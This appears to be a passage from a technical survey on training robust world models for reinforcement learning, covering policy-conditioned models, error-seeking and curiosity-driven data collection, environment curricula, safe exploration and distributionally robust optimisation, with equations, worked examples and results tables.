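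The last test took place on a large food-delivery platform that pays couriers an extra allowance when too few are available. Human experts had set the allowances, raising them during shortages. Ordinary models trained on the logs mostly learned that higher allowances reduce the number of orders couriers accept, so a planner using these models would have cancelled the allowances. In all six cities studied, GALILEO predicted that higher allowances increase the number of accepted orders.

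Chen and colleagues then divided each city into two parts, using the model to set allowances in one and keeping the experts' policy in the other. They compared the change in each part over 14 days with the 10 days before. The share of orders that a courier accepted within five minutes rose by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points more under the new policy. The improvement in every city is encouraging, but the published summary gives no margins of error. Because the control group used the experts' policy, the test shows that the whole system was useful but not how much adversarial training contributed.

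### Models that adapt to the policy

A later line of work adapts the model to each policy instead of seeking one model that serves them all. In *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable*, which shares some authors with GALILEO, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a model with limited capacity should allocate it differently for different policies. Their model takes a description of the policy as an extra input. In the three-action example, it could use a success probability of 0.9 for the policy that chooses A and 0.1 for the one that chooses B, which would remove the conflict over the shared $q$.

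A recurrent network produces the description by summarising the states and actions so far as a vector. Part of the training loss measures how well another network predicts the policy's next action from this vector, so that the vector describes the policy. The approach needs data from several different behaviour policies, whereas GALILEO was designed for data from one.

Their analysis bounds the model's average total variation error on a new policy $\pi$. If $\mu$ is one of the behaviour policies, the error is at most

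$$\text{error on }\mu\;+\;L\,W_1(d_\pi,d_\mu)\;-\;C(\pi,\mu).$$

The second term is the Wasserstein distance between the two policies' occupancy measures, multiplied by a constant $L$ that limits how quickly the model's error can change between nearby state-action pairs. The third is the "adaptation gain", the improvement from using the description of $\pi$ instead of that of $\mu$. The theory does not show that this gain is positive, so whether adaptation helps has to be tested by experiment. On HalfCheetah, the gain rose and then fell as the new policy moved away from the old one.

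On three evaluation tasks, the average normalised error was 0.21 with the policy description and 0.51 without it. A model with the same kind of recurrent network but no policy description had an error of 0.37. The architecture therefore accounts for almost half of the improvement, and the rest depends on the loss term that trains the network to describe the policy. Chen, Chen and colleagues also used the model to choose among 20 versions of a policy saved near the end of training. The versions chosen with it achieved on average 72% of the possible improvement over a typical version, compared with 12% for those chosen with the ordinary model. They note that their theory assumes unlimited data from each behaviour policy and that they focus on evaluation. A planner that optimises a policy inside such a model also changes the model, which may create new ways to exploit it.

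*WHALE* (2024) applies the same idea, under the name "behaviour-conditioning", to world models for robots that learn from images. It identifies how to reliably estimate uncertainty in imagined images as a separate unsolved problem.

### Where the data have no support

All these methods need data on the relevant state-action pairs. If a policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, the density ratio is undefined there because its denominator is zero. Two models that differ only at such pairs have the same weighted loss under any weights and any value function, because every term of the loss refers to a recorded pair, where the models agree. Their worst-case losses are therefore also equal. Voloshin and colleagues prove that, in their method, a loss of zero identifies the true transition function only where the data have positive density, even if $\mathcal W$ and $\mathcal V$ contain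 all square-integrable functions.

In the three-action example, suppose the model has separate success probabilities for A and B, but the records contain no trial of B. Models that give B a success probability of 0.1 or 0.9 then fit the data equally well. The first leads the planner to choose A, which yields 0.72, and the second leads it to choose B, which yields 0.1. A sample of 100 records drawn in the original proportions has no trial of B 37% of the time, so a dataset can lack support for an action that the behaviour policy sometimes chose.

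A policy that spends 1% of its discounted time outside the data's support can add 0.01 to the average total variation in the simulation lemma. At $\gamma=0.99$, that leaves almost no guarantee. Reweighting the records cannot reduce this error.

In continuous spaces, almost no state-action pair occurs twice, so every prediction relies on nearby records and some assumption about smoothness. GALILEO's success with almost no exploration depends on such an assumption. The controller never departed from its rule by more than 0.05, yet the test covered the whole range of pushes. The true effect of a push in this task is linear, so a network that learns the right slope from small departures can extrapolate correctly. If strong pushes had the opposite effect, the records would look much the same, but the extrapolation would be wrong.

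Requiring a minimum amount of randomness in GALILEO's imitated policy does not remove the limit either. The policy then takes unrecorded actions inside the model, but the dataset does not contain their real outcomes. The discriminators can only test whether the predicted states resemble recorded ones, so training favours models in which unrecorded actions lead back to states like those in the dataset.

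Video world models show a related problem. *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to the actions of OpenVLA, a robot policy that had helped to collect the world model's training data. The model greatly overestimated how often the noisy versions succeeded, apparently because it generated successful outcomes for unfamiliar actions. It still ranked the policies correctly, but it might not do so for other policies whose actions the training data doesn't cover.

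MOReL, which Voloshin and colleagues used for the pendulum, handles the problem by keeping the policy away from states where the models disagree. This can prevent a bad plan, but it also rules out good actions nobody has tried. A practitioner can find out which of two models is right about an unrecorded action only by trying the action or by using outside knowledge, such as a law of physics.

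## Collecting new data where the model is wrong

A learner that can act in the real environment can try actions missing from its dataset. In Ross and Bagnell's repeated play, the learner runs whichever policy looks best in the current model, which exposes actions that the model overrates but may leave underrated ones untried. The learner can instead train an exploration policy whose reward is the model's error, so that it seeks out both overrated and underrated actions. In the earlier case where the model wrongly gave both A and B a success probability of 0.5 and the planner kept choosing C, this exploration policy would get no reward from C and would try A or B instead.

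### How new data tighten the guarantee

Dann and colleagues start from a bound on the value gap, their Lemma 4. With the Wasserstein distance as the measure of error, it gives

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|V_\pi(P)-V_\pi(\hat P)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\kappa\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_{\text{data}}}\big[W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

Here $\kappa$ is the coverage constant, and $L$ is the largest change in a policy's value in the model per unit of distance between states. A wrong prediction therefore changes the expected value of the next state by at most $L$ times its Wasserstein error. By the simulation lemma, a policy's value in the model differs from its true value by at most $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ times the model's average error over the policy's occupancy measure. That average is at most $\kappa$ times the average error on the data.

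In the three-action example, the least-squares model has an average error of 0.016 on the original data, and $\kappa$ is 100 for an adversary that can choose A or B. Their product is 1.6, which guarantees nothing because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. If the learner collects trials of B until they make up half the data, $\kappa$ falls to 2 and the same model's average error rises to 0.4, so the product is 0.8, close to the true worst error of 0.792. Refitting with a separate probability for each gamble then reduces the worst error to zero.

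In a larger problem, nobody knows in advance which pairs correspond to B. The data should cover the policies that would exploit the model, but those policies depend on the model, which depends on the data.

### The Error-MDP

Dann and colleagues propose to search for these policies with reinforcement learning. Their Error-MDP has the same states, actions and transitions as the real environment, but its reward is the model's one-step error:

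$$r_{\text{err}}(s,a)=W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

A policy earns a high return by reaching pairs where the model predicts badly and staying among them. Writing $V_\pi^{\text{err}}$ for this return, their Theorem 9 is

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|V_\pi(P)-V_\pi(\hat P)\big|\;\le\;\gamma L\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V_\pi^{\text{err}}.$$

The proof follows the argument for Lemma 4 but omits its last step. A policy's average error over its own occupancy measure, divided by $1-\gamma$, is its return in the Error-MDP, so the policy's value gap is at most $\gamma L$ times that return. Taking the maximum on both sides gives the theorem.

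They call this result a duality and describe the two problems as formally equivalent. They also write that it proves that maximising model error is the adversary's optimal strategy. But the theorem only bounds the value gap from above, so a policy that finds large model errors can still have a small value gap.

Suppose a robot can either wait or push a box. At every step it waits, the model misplaces a rolling ball by 10 cm, but the ball has no effect on reward. If the robot pushes, the model misplaces the box by 1 cm, and this error determines whether the robot earns a reward of 1 at the next step, after which the episode ends. At $\gamma=0.9$, waiting forever gives a total discounted error of 100 cm and a value gap of zero, while pushing immediately gives an error of 1 cm and a value gap of 0.9. The best policy in the Error-MDP therefore waits forever and never discovers the box error,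 the only one that affects reward. With $L$ equal to 1 per centimetre, the bound is 90, which is 100 times the true worst gap.

The theorem is still useful in the other direction, since if no policy can collect much error, no policy has a large value gap. But using this as a guarantee requires finding the best policy in the Error-MDP, or one close to it. A search that stops too early underestimates the largest possible return and makes the model look safer than it is.

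The constant $L$ may also be very large. Dann and colleagues derive a formula for it that applies only if small differences between states grow more slowly than discounting shrinks them. At $\gamma=0.99$, growth of 2% per step violates this condition. The condition is hard to meet at impacts and joint limits, where a tiny change in position can change the outcome completely, and where learned models of robots also tend to be wrong.

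### Algorithm 3

The error reward depends on the true distribution of next states, so a critic has to estimate it from samples. Algorithm 3 repeats four steps:

1. Sample transitions from the current data distribution.
2. Update the critic to increase the difference between its average scores for real and predicted next states.
3. Update the model to reduce this difference.
4. Choose the next data distribution, giving each state-action pair a share proportional to its estimated error.

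Step 4 requires a generative model, in which the learner can sample any pair it likes. For systems that have to start from an ordinary starting state, Dann and colleagues replace this step with an exploration policy. They train it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the reward

$$r_{\text{sample}}=\alpha\,r_{\text{task}}+D(s,a,s')-\mathbb E_{x\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[D(s,a,x)\big],$$

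where $D$ is the critic's score and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the ordinary task reward. The last two terms cancel on average when the model is perfect, even if the environment is random. Static on a television screen therefore stops attracting the explorer once the model has learned its statistics.

The explorer's objective includes the task reward because an explorer that sought only model error might spend its time on irrelevant dynamics, such as the chaotic motion of a fallen robot. In effect, the explorer looks for the largest error among policies that do the task reasonably well. This saves data, but it can also miss an error that matters. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward for a fallen robot, a policy trained in the model will learn to fall, and an explorer that has to get real task reward will rarely collect the data that would correct the prediction.

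Dann and colleagues argue that the critic's mistakes correct themselves. If it overestimates the error at some pair, the next round collects data there and the estimate falls. The argument does not work for underestimates, because a pair with an estimated error near zero gets almost no new data. Their finite-time guarantee for the algorithm avoids this problem by assuming that the data of every round covers all policies of interest with the same constant $\kappa$, although the active sampling was supposed to improve coverage.

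### Curiosity and ensemble disagreement

The idea of rewarding a program for reaching situations it cannot predict goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, according to *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020). The simplest version of this curiosity reward is the difference between the predicted and the observed next state. With this reward, the program keeps being rewarded for random events, however good the model is. It also learns how surprising a state is only after visiting it, and once the model has trained on that visit, the state may no longer be worth revisiting.

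*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) instead trains several models on the same experience and rewards the variance of their predictions. Plan2Explore, the method of Sekar and colleagues, applies this idea inside a learned world model. It uses five small networks, each of which predicts an encoding of the next camera image. If $\mu_k(s,a)$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar\mu(s,a)$ the average prediction, the reward for $K$ networks is

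$$r_{\text{explore}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big\|^2.$$

The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions differ where data are scarce. With enough data they all converge to the average outcome, even when the outcome is random, and the reward shrinks. The formula doesn't use the real outcome, so the explorer can also compute the reward for states that have only been predicted by the model. Sekar and colleagues train the exploration policy entirely inside the model, run it in the environment, retrain the model on the new data and repeat. A variant that could plan only one step beyond recorded states performed worse.

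The reward approximates expected information gain, which is the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the uncertainty that would remain if the right model were known. The networks all assume the same fixed amount of noise, so the second term is constant and the reward depends only on how much their predictions differ. The explorer therefore gets no reward for learning how much noise there is in different places.

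Ensemble disagreement indicates a lack of data, which is different from model error. Suppose five copies of the one-parameter model from the three-action example train on the original data. They all settle near $q=0.892$, so they agree about B and are all wrong by 0.792. An explorer driven by the true error, if the learner could measure it, would try B. But it would keep trying B after thousands of trials, even though no value of $q$ fits both gambles, whereas an explorer driven by disagreement would move on.

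Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images, running each experiment three times. The agent explored without any reward, and only afterwards trained a policy for each task inside its model. It performed nearly as well as Dreamer, an agent that received the task reward throughout, and did better on one hopping task. Another test used data from a Dreamer agent that had learned only to make a simulated cheetah run forward. These data were no better than data from random exploration for learning to run backward or flip, while Plan2Explore's model was good enough for learning to run and flip in both directions.

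Later work uses the same signal for other purposes. *InDRiVE* (2025) trains a driving model without rewards by exploring where an ensemble's predictions disagree, and *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a world model's curiosity signal to collect images for a robot's vision system.

### What Dann and colleagues measured

Their first experiment illustrates Algorithm 3 in a small two-dimensional world. An agent has to cross a unit square from left to right through a gap 0.1 wide in a central wall. Wind in the gap pushes the agent down by 0.05 per step, enough to carry it from the centre of the gap to its edge. The initial data came from random actions at uniformly chosen starting points, so little of it covered the gap. The critic identified the wall and the windy passage as the areas of high error, the next rounds sampled heavily there, and the final model reproduced the wind. Dann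 and colleagues suggest that a model trained on uniform data would probably miss the wind, but they show no such model for comparison.

The second experiment used five simulated control tasks with 3 to 23 state variables. Each has sensitive regions where the dynamics change abruptly, such as where a foot hits the ground. The initial data under-represented these regions, and the test data covered the whole space uniformly. The table gives the root mean squared prediction error, averaged over five runs.

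| Task | Average error: ordinary training | Average error: Algorithm 3 | Sensitive regions: ordinary training | Sensitive regions: Algorithm 3 | Reduction in sensitive regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20 times |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55 times |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86 times |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86 times |
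| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74 times |

Error in the sensitive regions fell on every task. On Pendulum, the average error rose, which Dann and colleagues interpret as the model's capacity shifting from easy regions to important ones. There was no such shift on HalfCheetah, where the sensitive regions were barely harder than average to begin with, and the sensitive-region and average errors fell by almost the same factor.

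The baseline in this experiment trained only on the biased initial data, while Algorithm 3 could sample new transitions anywhere. Almost any data from the neglected regions would probably have helped. A fairer comparison would give ordinary training the same number of new transitions, drawn uniformly or chosen by ensemble disagreement. Uniform sampling would be an especially demanding control because the test data were also uniform. Without that control, the table shows that active collection can repair a biased dataset, but not that a critic is the best way to choose new data or that the minimax objective caused the improvement.

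In the third experiment, both methods collected a million steps in the real environment, which was a standard simulator. The experimenters then trained a new policy from scratch in each learned model and tested it in the real environment. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging it up, swinging up a pendulum, and reaching for a target with an arm. Over five runs, policies trained in the models from Algorithm 3 came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's models failed on all but the balancing task.

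This time the baseline collected its own data, using SAC to maximise the task reward, while Algorithm 3 used an equal mixture of task reward and the critic's error estimate. Both final simulators were networks trained by maximum likelihood, so the difference in results comes from the data. This is good evidence that seeking reward alone produces poor data for a simulator, even for the task that supplied the reward. One likely reason is that a policy that has learned to hold a pendulum upright mostly collects data near that position, but a new policy must first learn to get the pendulum upright.

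Dann and colleagues observe that the error term in the Error-MDP acts as an exploration bonus when $\alpha$ is large. Their comparison does not show that the Error-MDP explores better than earlier methods, because it did not include Plan2Explore, random exploration or other curiosity rewards.

### Choosing which environment to explore

So far the explorer has acted in a single environment. But a robot may have to work on many kinds of terrain or with different numbers of objects, and then we have to choose which environment to collect data from next. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) treats this choice as a minimax problem over environments.

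Let $\theta$ describe one version of the environment, such as the steepness of the ground, and let $\hat\pi_{\theta,R}$ be the best policy in the model for version $\theta$ and reward function $R$. They look for the model that solves

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{\theta,R}\;\big[\text{policy regret of }\hat\pi_{\theta,R}\text{ in the real environment }\theta\text{ with reward }R\big].$$

Because of the maximum over reward functions, the model has to be useful for tasks that nobody has specified yet, and it can no longer ignore background static.

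To make the objective tractable, Rigter and colleagues bound the regret by the value gaps of the best real policy and the best policy in the model, and apply the simulation lemma to each. Both policies depend on the unknown reward, so the proof replaces them with an exploration policy that finds the largest average error of all. The regret for any reward function is then at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim \hat d_{\text{explore},\theta}}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

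The tighter form of the simulation lemma gives 2 instead of 4. The occupancy measure $\hat d$ is the explorer's in the model, whereas the Error-MDP uses real transitions. An explorer can therefore be trained on model rollouts without using real steps. The argument assumes that the planner finds the best policy in the model and that the model's internal encoding of past observations keeps all relevant information. Like Theorem 9, it gives only an upper bound.

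The resulting algorithm, WAKER (weighted acquisition of knowledge across environments for robustness), cannot compute the true error, so it estimates the error in each environment from ensemble disagreement along imagined trajectories. In 20% of episodes it chooses an environment uniformly at random. In the rest it samples environment $\theta$ with probability proportional to $\exp(e_\theta/\eta)$, where $e_\theta$ is the normalised error estimate and a smaller $\eta$ favours environments with high estimates more strongly. With $\eta=1$ and three environments whose estimates are 0, 1 and 2, the environments receive about 14%, 26% and 60% of all episodes. By default, Plan2Explore chooses the actions within each episode.

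Rigter and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of simulated task. In Clean Up, an agent pushes coloured blocks to their places in rooms of different sizes, and in Car Clean Up it does so with a car. In Terrain Walker and Terrain Hopper, simulated robots move over uneven ground. After training each model for six days without rewards, they trained policies inside the model and ran those policies in 100 random environments. The table gives average performance on the worst 10 environments, over five seeds. In "expert weighting", the experimenters used their own knowledge to favour complex environments.

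| Task | WAKER | Uniform sampling | Hardest environment only | Expert weighting | WAKER with random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, sorting | 0.711 | 0.397 | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.007 |
| Car Clean Up, sorting | 0.894 | 0.665 | 0.041 | 0.624 | 0.433 |
| Terrain Walker, walking | 818 | 749 | 543 | 792 | 244 |
| Terrain Walker, flipping | 955 | 936 | 963 | 952 | 879 |
| Terrain Hopper, hopping | 342 | 279 | 223 | 346 | 9 |

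Unlike the experiments of Dann and colleagues, these vary how environments are chosen while keeping the exploration method fixed, so the comparison with uniform sampling isolates the effect of following the error estimates. The effect was large for moving blocks and smaller for terrain, where expert weighting did about as well. WAKER's models also had lower prediction errors than those from uniform sampling on the worst 10% of trajectories, as the theory suggests they should. Average performance over all 100 environments was similar or better.

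The last column shows how much the results depend on the agent's actions. In Clean Up, Plan2Explore with uniformly chosen environments scored 0.397, while WAKER with random actions scored 0.007. Random movements seldom push a block anywhere useful, whichever room the agent is in, so a good choice of environment cannot make up for them. Rigter and colleagues say that needing a capable explorer is a limitation in more complex worlds.

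The scores are also an imperfect substitute for the regret in the theory. Nobody knows the best possible performance in each environment, so a low score may reflect a difficult environment or a bad model.

### Why training only on the hardest case fails

Training on the hardest environment alone gave worse results than uniform sampling on most tasks, even though the objective concerns the worst case. Training only on the worst case can make another case the worst. In the three-action example, a model trained only on A predicts 0.9 for both gambles and is wrong about B by 0.8. Training only on B gives a prediction of 0.1 for both and the same error on A. The model needs data on both gambles to reach the minimax prediction of 0.5.

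Another reason more flexible models need varied data is that a model trained on only one environment has to extrapolate to all the others. The "hardest" environment in these experiments was the most complex one, and training on it alone scored 0.041 on Car Clean Up. This approach did better when the test environments were more complex than those in training. On terrain steeper than any in training, walking robots scored 665 after training on the hardest environment alone, against 660 with WAKER and 603 with uniform sampling. On Clean Up with an extra block, training on the hardest environment alone scored 0.475, above uniform sampling's 0.329 but below WAKER's 0.530.

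*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares ways of choosing terrain when training policies for simulated four-legged robots. For every robot, the top group on one set of random test levels included a method that trained on easy levels. Some of these methods adapted to the learner's progress, but others used a fixed mixture of levels, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the easy levels themselves. The study used one learning algorithm and one training budget, and it did not involve learned dynamics models. Still, it is a reason to compare any adaptive method with a simple fixed mixture. WAKER beat such a mixture on the block-moving tasks but only matched it on some of the terrain tasks.

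### Data collection for robot world models

According to *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026), active data collection is still uncommon for modern world models. The paper also questions whether collection should follow the model's errors. It treats the usefulness of data as largely independent of the model and looks for data in which the robot's actions strongly influence what happens. It contrasts this with concurrent work by Hansen and Wang, which sends the robot where the model's predictions are unstable.

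*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does use the model's errors to choose data, but it selects from existing recordings instead of running an explorer. A small network learns to predict where a video world model will be wrong, such as around a robot's arms or at points of contact. The method then chooses 40% of a pool of about 18,000 episodes from 50 simulated tasks. Tasks with high predicted error get larger shares, easier tasks keep smaller ones, and episodes within each task are chosen at random. Liu and colleagues report that this produced better models than several scoring methods, and better models than selecting the episodes with the highest error. This agrees with WAKER's results, though the method can only choose among situations already recorded.

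Data collection on real robots has so far more often sought variety than situations where the model is wrong. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm play with objects for up to eight hours without supervision. A vision-language model proposes tasks based on the scene, and a general-purpose robot policy attempts them. Small changes in an instruction's wording often produce very different movements, including failures. Yin and colleagues point out that this method needs no curiosity reward and produces behaviour more like that of the policies the model will later simulate.

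With six hours of data from each source, a model trained on robot play predicted missed grasps better than one trained on human demonstrations, with an image error of 0.066 against 0.080. For successful grasps the errors were close, at 0.082 and 0.084. Play therefore helped most with the failures that demonstrations leave out. Training on human play reduced the error on missed grasps to 0.071, which is most of the improvement seen with robot play, so the variety of the data mattered more than who produced it. The experiments did not include an explorer that seeks out model errors, so they don't show whether one would have collected more useful data in six hours.

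### The safety cost

An error-seeking policy tends to be more dangerous than an ordinary one. Recorded data seldom contain collisions and falls, so models predict them badly, and rewarding the explorer for model error pushes it towards these events. This is harmless in a simulator. The setup of Yin and colleagues limits the movement of each joint and has the robot retrieve objects that drift out of reach, but someone who already knows what is dangerous has to write such rules.

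*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general method, which explores only with policies that are safe even under pessimistic assumptions. The learner keeps a set of all models consistent with the data so far and computes a policy's expected harm, such as the number of collisions, under the worst of them. It starts with at least one policy known to be safe. It admits a new policy if the worst-case harm of one of the known safe policies, plus a penalty for how much the two policies differ, stays within a fixed limit. With a limit of 10 and a worst-case harm of 6, it can admit policies with a penalty of up to 4. If more data reduce the worst-case harm to 5, the largest allowed penalty rises to 5.

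The learner runs the admitted policy whose trajectories have the highest model uncertainty. This combines optimism about learning with pessimism about safety. As and colleagues prove that exploration stays within the safety limit with high probability if the dynamics are smooth and the uncertainty estimates are reliable. Their version for camera images uses neural networks, for which these conditions are hard to verify. It had significantly fewer safety violations than the alternatives in simulated tests, but this is a weaker result than the theorem's guarantee.

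Two later papers address the drawbacks of this caution. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents a method that reduces uncertainty only where it affects the task, and stops exploring once even a pessimistic estimate of the reward is close to the best achievable. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) meets the need for a safe starting policy by training a conservative one beforehand, for instance from a simulator or existing data.

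None of these methods collects data outside the safe set. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward for a dangerous manoeuvre, a policy trained in the model can still learn the manoeuvre, and safe exploration will not reveal the mistake. A minimax guarantee based on such data can therefore cover only policies that stay within the explored region, and a planner that uses the model must stay there too.

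## Limiting the adversary to a ball around the data

In minimax model training, finding the policy with the largest error is a hard problem of its own. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses a simpler adversary, which can pick any data distribution within a fixed distance of the recorded one. The learner solves

$$\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal M}\;\sup_{Q:\,D(Q,\,d_{\text{data}})\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim Q}\big[\ell(\hat P;s,a,s')\big],$$

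where $\ell$ is the loss on a single transition, $D$ measures the distance between distributions and $\rho$ is the radius of the ball. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to statistics, operations research and control theory.

The inner maximisation ranges over infinitely many distributions. For the usual choices of $D$, a dual formula replaces it with a minimisation over one or two numbers, which a program can carry out alongside ordinary training.

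### Reweighting the records

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on each of eight recorded transitions, 1 on a ninth and 3 on a tenth. The mean loss is 0.48. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, so at level 0.2 it is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2.0.

CVaR is also the worst case over a set of distributions. The adversary can multiply each record's weight by anything from 0 to $1/\alpha$, as long as the average weight stays at 1. At level 0.2, it gives the two worst records a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0. The dual formula is

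$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The number $\eta$ is a threshold. At $\eta=0.1$ the average excess over the threshold is 0.38, and $0.1+5\times0.38=2.0$. The smallest threshold that attains the minimum is the value at risk, as *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) notes. During training, only records above the threshold affect the model, and each has $1/\alpha$ times its usual influence.

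A KL ball gives smoother weights. If the adversary can choose any $Q$ whose KL divergence from the data is at most $\rho$, the worst expected loss is

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\},$$

and each record's weight is proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. A larger radius means a smaller $\lambda$ and more weight on the largest losses.

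The chi-squared distance is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the data, where $w$ is the weight of a record. Its dual resembles the one for CVaR:

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

Here each record's weight grows in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the threshold. As long as every weight stays positive, the worst-case loss equals the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the losses, so training penalizes uneven losses as well as high ones.

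The table compares the weights for the ten transitions when each set is just large enough for a worst expected loss of 2.0.

| Uncertainty set | Weight at loss 0.1 | Weight at loss 1 | Weight at loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, level 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| KL ball, radius 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 6.28 |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 2.97 | 0.26 | 2.02 | 5.93 |

CVaR treats the losses of 1 and 3 alike, while the KL adversary gives the loss of 1 less than its ordinary weight and concentrates on the single worst record. All three are sensitive to outliers. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes DORO, a remedy that discards a fraction of the samples with the highest losses. In robot data, however, a sensor fault and a collision can both appear as a rare transition with a high loss, so DORO may discard the collision that the adversary should emphasise.

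### A guarantee for policies

CVaR has a direct link to policies. Suppose that, for every policy of interest, the density ratio $w_\pi(s,a)$ is never more than $k$. Then

$$\mathbb E_{d_\pi}[\ell]=\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[w_\pi\,\ell]\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/k}(\ell).$$

The equality follows from importance sampling. The density ratio is never negative, averages 1 over the data and never exceeds $k$, so it is one of the weightings available to the CVaR adversary at level $1/k$. The inequality follows because CVaR is the largest average loss that any of these weightings produces.

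The smallest valid $k$ is the coverage constant. If the ten transitions were the whole data distribution and $k$ were 5, no policy could have an expected loss above the CVaR bound of 2.0. Multiplying the mean loss by $k$ gives a weaker bound of 2.4. When the loss is total variation, the simulation lemma turns the CVaR bound into a bound on the value gap of every such policy, without a search over policies.

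The same assumption gives radii for the other two balls. If the density ratio is at most $k$, its logarithm is at most $\log k$, so the policy's KL divergence from the data is also at most $\log k$. The average of $w_\pi^2$ over the data is at most $k$ times the average of $w_\pi$, which is 1, so the chi-squared distance is at most $k-1$. Balls of these sizes contain every policy that the CVaR set covers, but also many other distributions. For the ten transitions and $k=5$, the worst expected loss is 2.24 in the chi-squared ball and 2.63 in the KL ball, compared with 2.0 for the CVaR set.

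### Distributions that no policy can produce

A ball around the recorded transitions lets the adversary change how often each outcome follows an action, which no policy can do because a policy controls only the actions.

In the three-action example, suppose half the records concern gamble A, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and half concern gamble B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The model has a separate probability for each, and the data are unlimited, so maximum likelihood training finds the right values. If the learner instead minimises the CVaR of the log loss at level 0.2, the adversary puts more weight on A's failures and B's successes until each gamble appears to succeed half the time. The learner then does best by predicting 0.5 for both. As before, a planner using these predictions chooses C and misses the higher reward of A.

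The remedy is to average the loss over outcomes at each state-action pair before taking the worst case. The policy bound still holds, since the density ratio depends only on the state and action. But averaging requires either an estimate of the expected loss at each pair or several records of the same pair, which are rare in continuous spaces.

The adversary can also put a policy in places that it could not reach often enough. Visits have to balance, so that time spent in a state comes from starting there or from arriving there:

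$$\sum_{a'}d(s',a')=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution over starting states. Suppose a robot starts on the floor, each attempt to climb onto a shelf succeeds with probability 0.05, and the robot stays on the shelf once it is there. At $\gamma=0.9$, a robot that always tries to climb spends 31% of its discounted time on the shelf, and no policy can spend more.

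Suppose the data are 31% shelf, 68% climbing attempts and 1% waiting on the floor. A CVaR adversary at level 0.2 can put all the weight on the shelf. If the model is wrong only there, the worst-case loss is more than three times the loss any policy could incur. The adversary can raise the share of waiting to only 5%, although a policy could wait all the time. If the model is wrong only about waiting, the worst-case loss over the ball is one-twentieth of the worst policy's loss. The ball is therefore too large in one direction and too small in another, and changing its radius cannot correct both.

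Adding the balance equation to the adversary's constraints would exclude the impossible distributions, but the equation contains the transition function that the learner is trying to find. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) avoids a related difficulty by working with the joint occupancy of states, actions and next states, so the adversary only has to choose importance weights on recorded data. It trains a policy to imitate an expert under changed dynamics, so its adversary alters the environment instead of the policy.

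### Moving the records

Reweighting can never introduce a situation missing from the data. A Wasserstein ball can, because its adversary moves records instead of changing their weights, and the radius limits the average distance moved. The dual formula is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb E_{z_0\sim\text{data}}\Big[\sup_z\big(\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_0)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary keeps each record's weight and moves the record from $z_0$ to the point $z$ that maximises the loss minus $\lambda$ times the distance moved. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) treats this as a way of generating adverse but plausible samples. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst-case average loss is at most $L\rho$ above the ordinary average. Penalising steep losses therefore has a similar effect to training against the adversary,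 which is one reason DRO is connected to regularisation.

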